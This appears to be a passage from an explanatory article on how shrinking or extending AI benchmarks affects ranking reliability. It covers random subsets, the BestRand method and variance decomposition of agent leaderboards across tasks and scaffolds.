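Removing questions from a benchmark at random adds noise without changing the kind of question, so it shows how noise alone affects both statistics. *Random Is Almost Enough?* proposes BestRand, which draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which a few test models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool of questions.

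The table gives its average rho with the full benchmark on LogicVista (visual reasoning problems), tau-bench (customer service), and GPQA. The spread ratios are a new calculation.

| Benchmark | rho, 20% kept | Expected spread ratio | rho, 50% kept | Expected spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| tau-bench | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| GPQA | 0.73 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

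A model's score on a random subset is its full score plus an error unrelated to that score. The covariance between the two sets of scores is therefore the variance of the full scores, and dividing by both standard deviations gives

r = full spread / subset spread

so the expected spread ratio is 1/r. The table uses rho in place of r. A fifth of GPQA would appear to separate the models 38% better than the whole test, but only because its scores are noisier. In the fitted line, the slope b would be 1 and the increase in spread would all come from e.

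These results are also a reason to measure the ceiling separately for each benchmark, because a rho of 0.73 would be poor for a fifth of LogicVista but normal for a fifth of GPQA.

With a fifth of the questions left, BestRand reduced the average error in the scores on 44 text benchmarks from 2.11 to 1.73 points. But it hardly improved the rankings, with a rho of 0.725 on GPQA compared with 0.717 for a random subset. This makes sense because the method mainly avoids subsets that are too easy or too hard for all the models, and such subsets wouldn't change the order.

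### When more tasks don't help

If shortening a benchmark makes its ranking less reliable, adding tasks should make it more reliable. For AI agents, the gain can be tiny. Hardy and colleagues split the noise in agent leaderboards into parts and estimated the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(n × k))

M is the variance of the models' true scores. T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, S is the variance from some models working better with particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. The benchmark has n tasks and k scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × k) but leaves S/k unchanged.

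Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, has 300 tasks, and the estimated reliability of its model ranking is 0.148. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise that only to 0.153. If the same models ran the same tasks under two different scaffolds, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores would be 0.151, with a wide 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. Averaging over five scaffolds would increase the reliability to about 0.47.

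The same leaderboards rank complete agents, including their scaffolds, much more reliably than they rank models alone. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. A company choosing a finished agent can therefore treat the scaffold's effect as part of what it is buying. Someone checking whether a repaired benchmark still ranks the underlying models the same way would often learn more by running the original and repaired versions with a second scaffold than by adding tasks.

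Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks when the goal is to rank models on agent tasks in general. For the same number of tasks, they project a reliability of 0.75 with nine benchmarks and 0.44 with one. They also estimated each model's general ability from the nine benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four other agent benchmarks. The average tau was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average scores, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.
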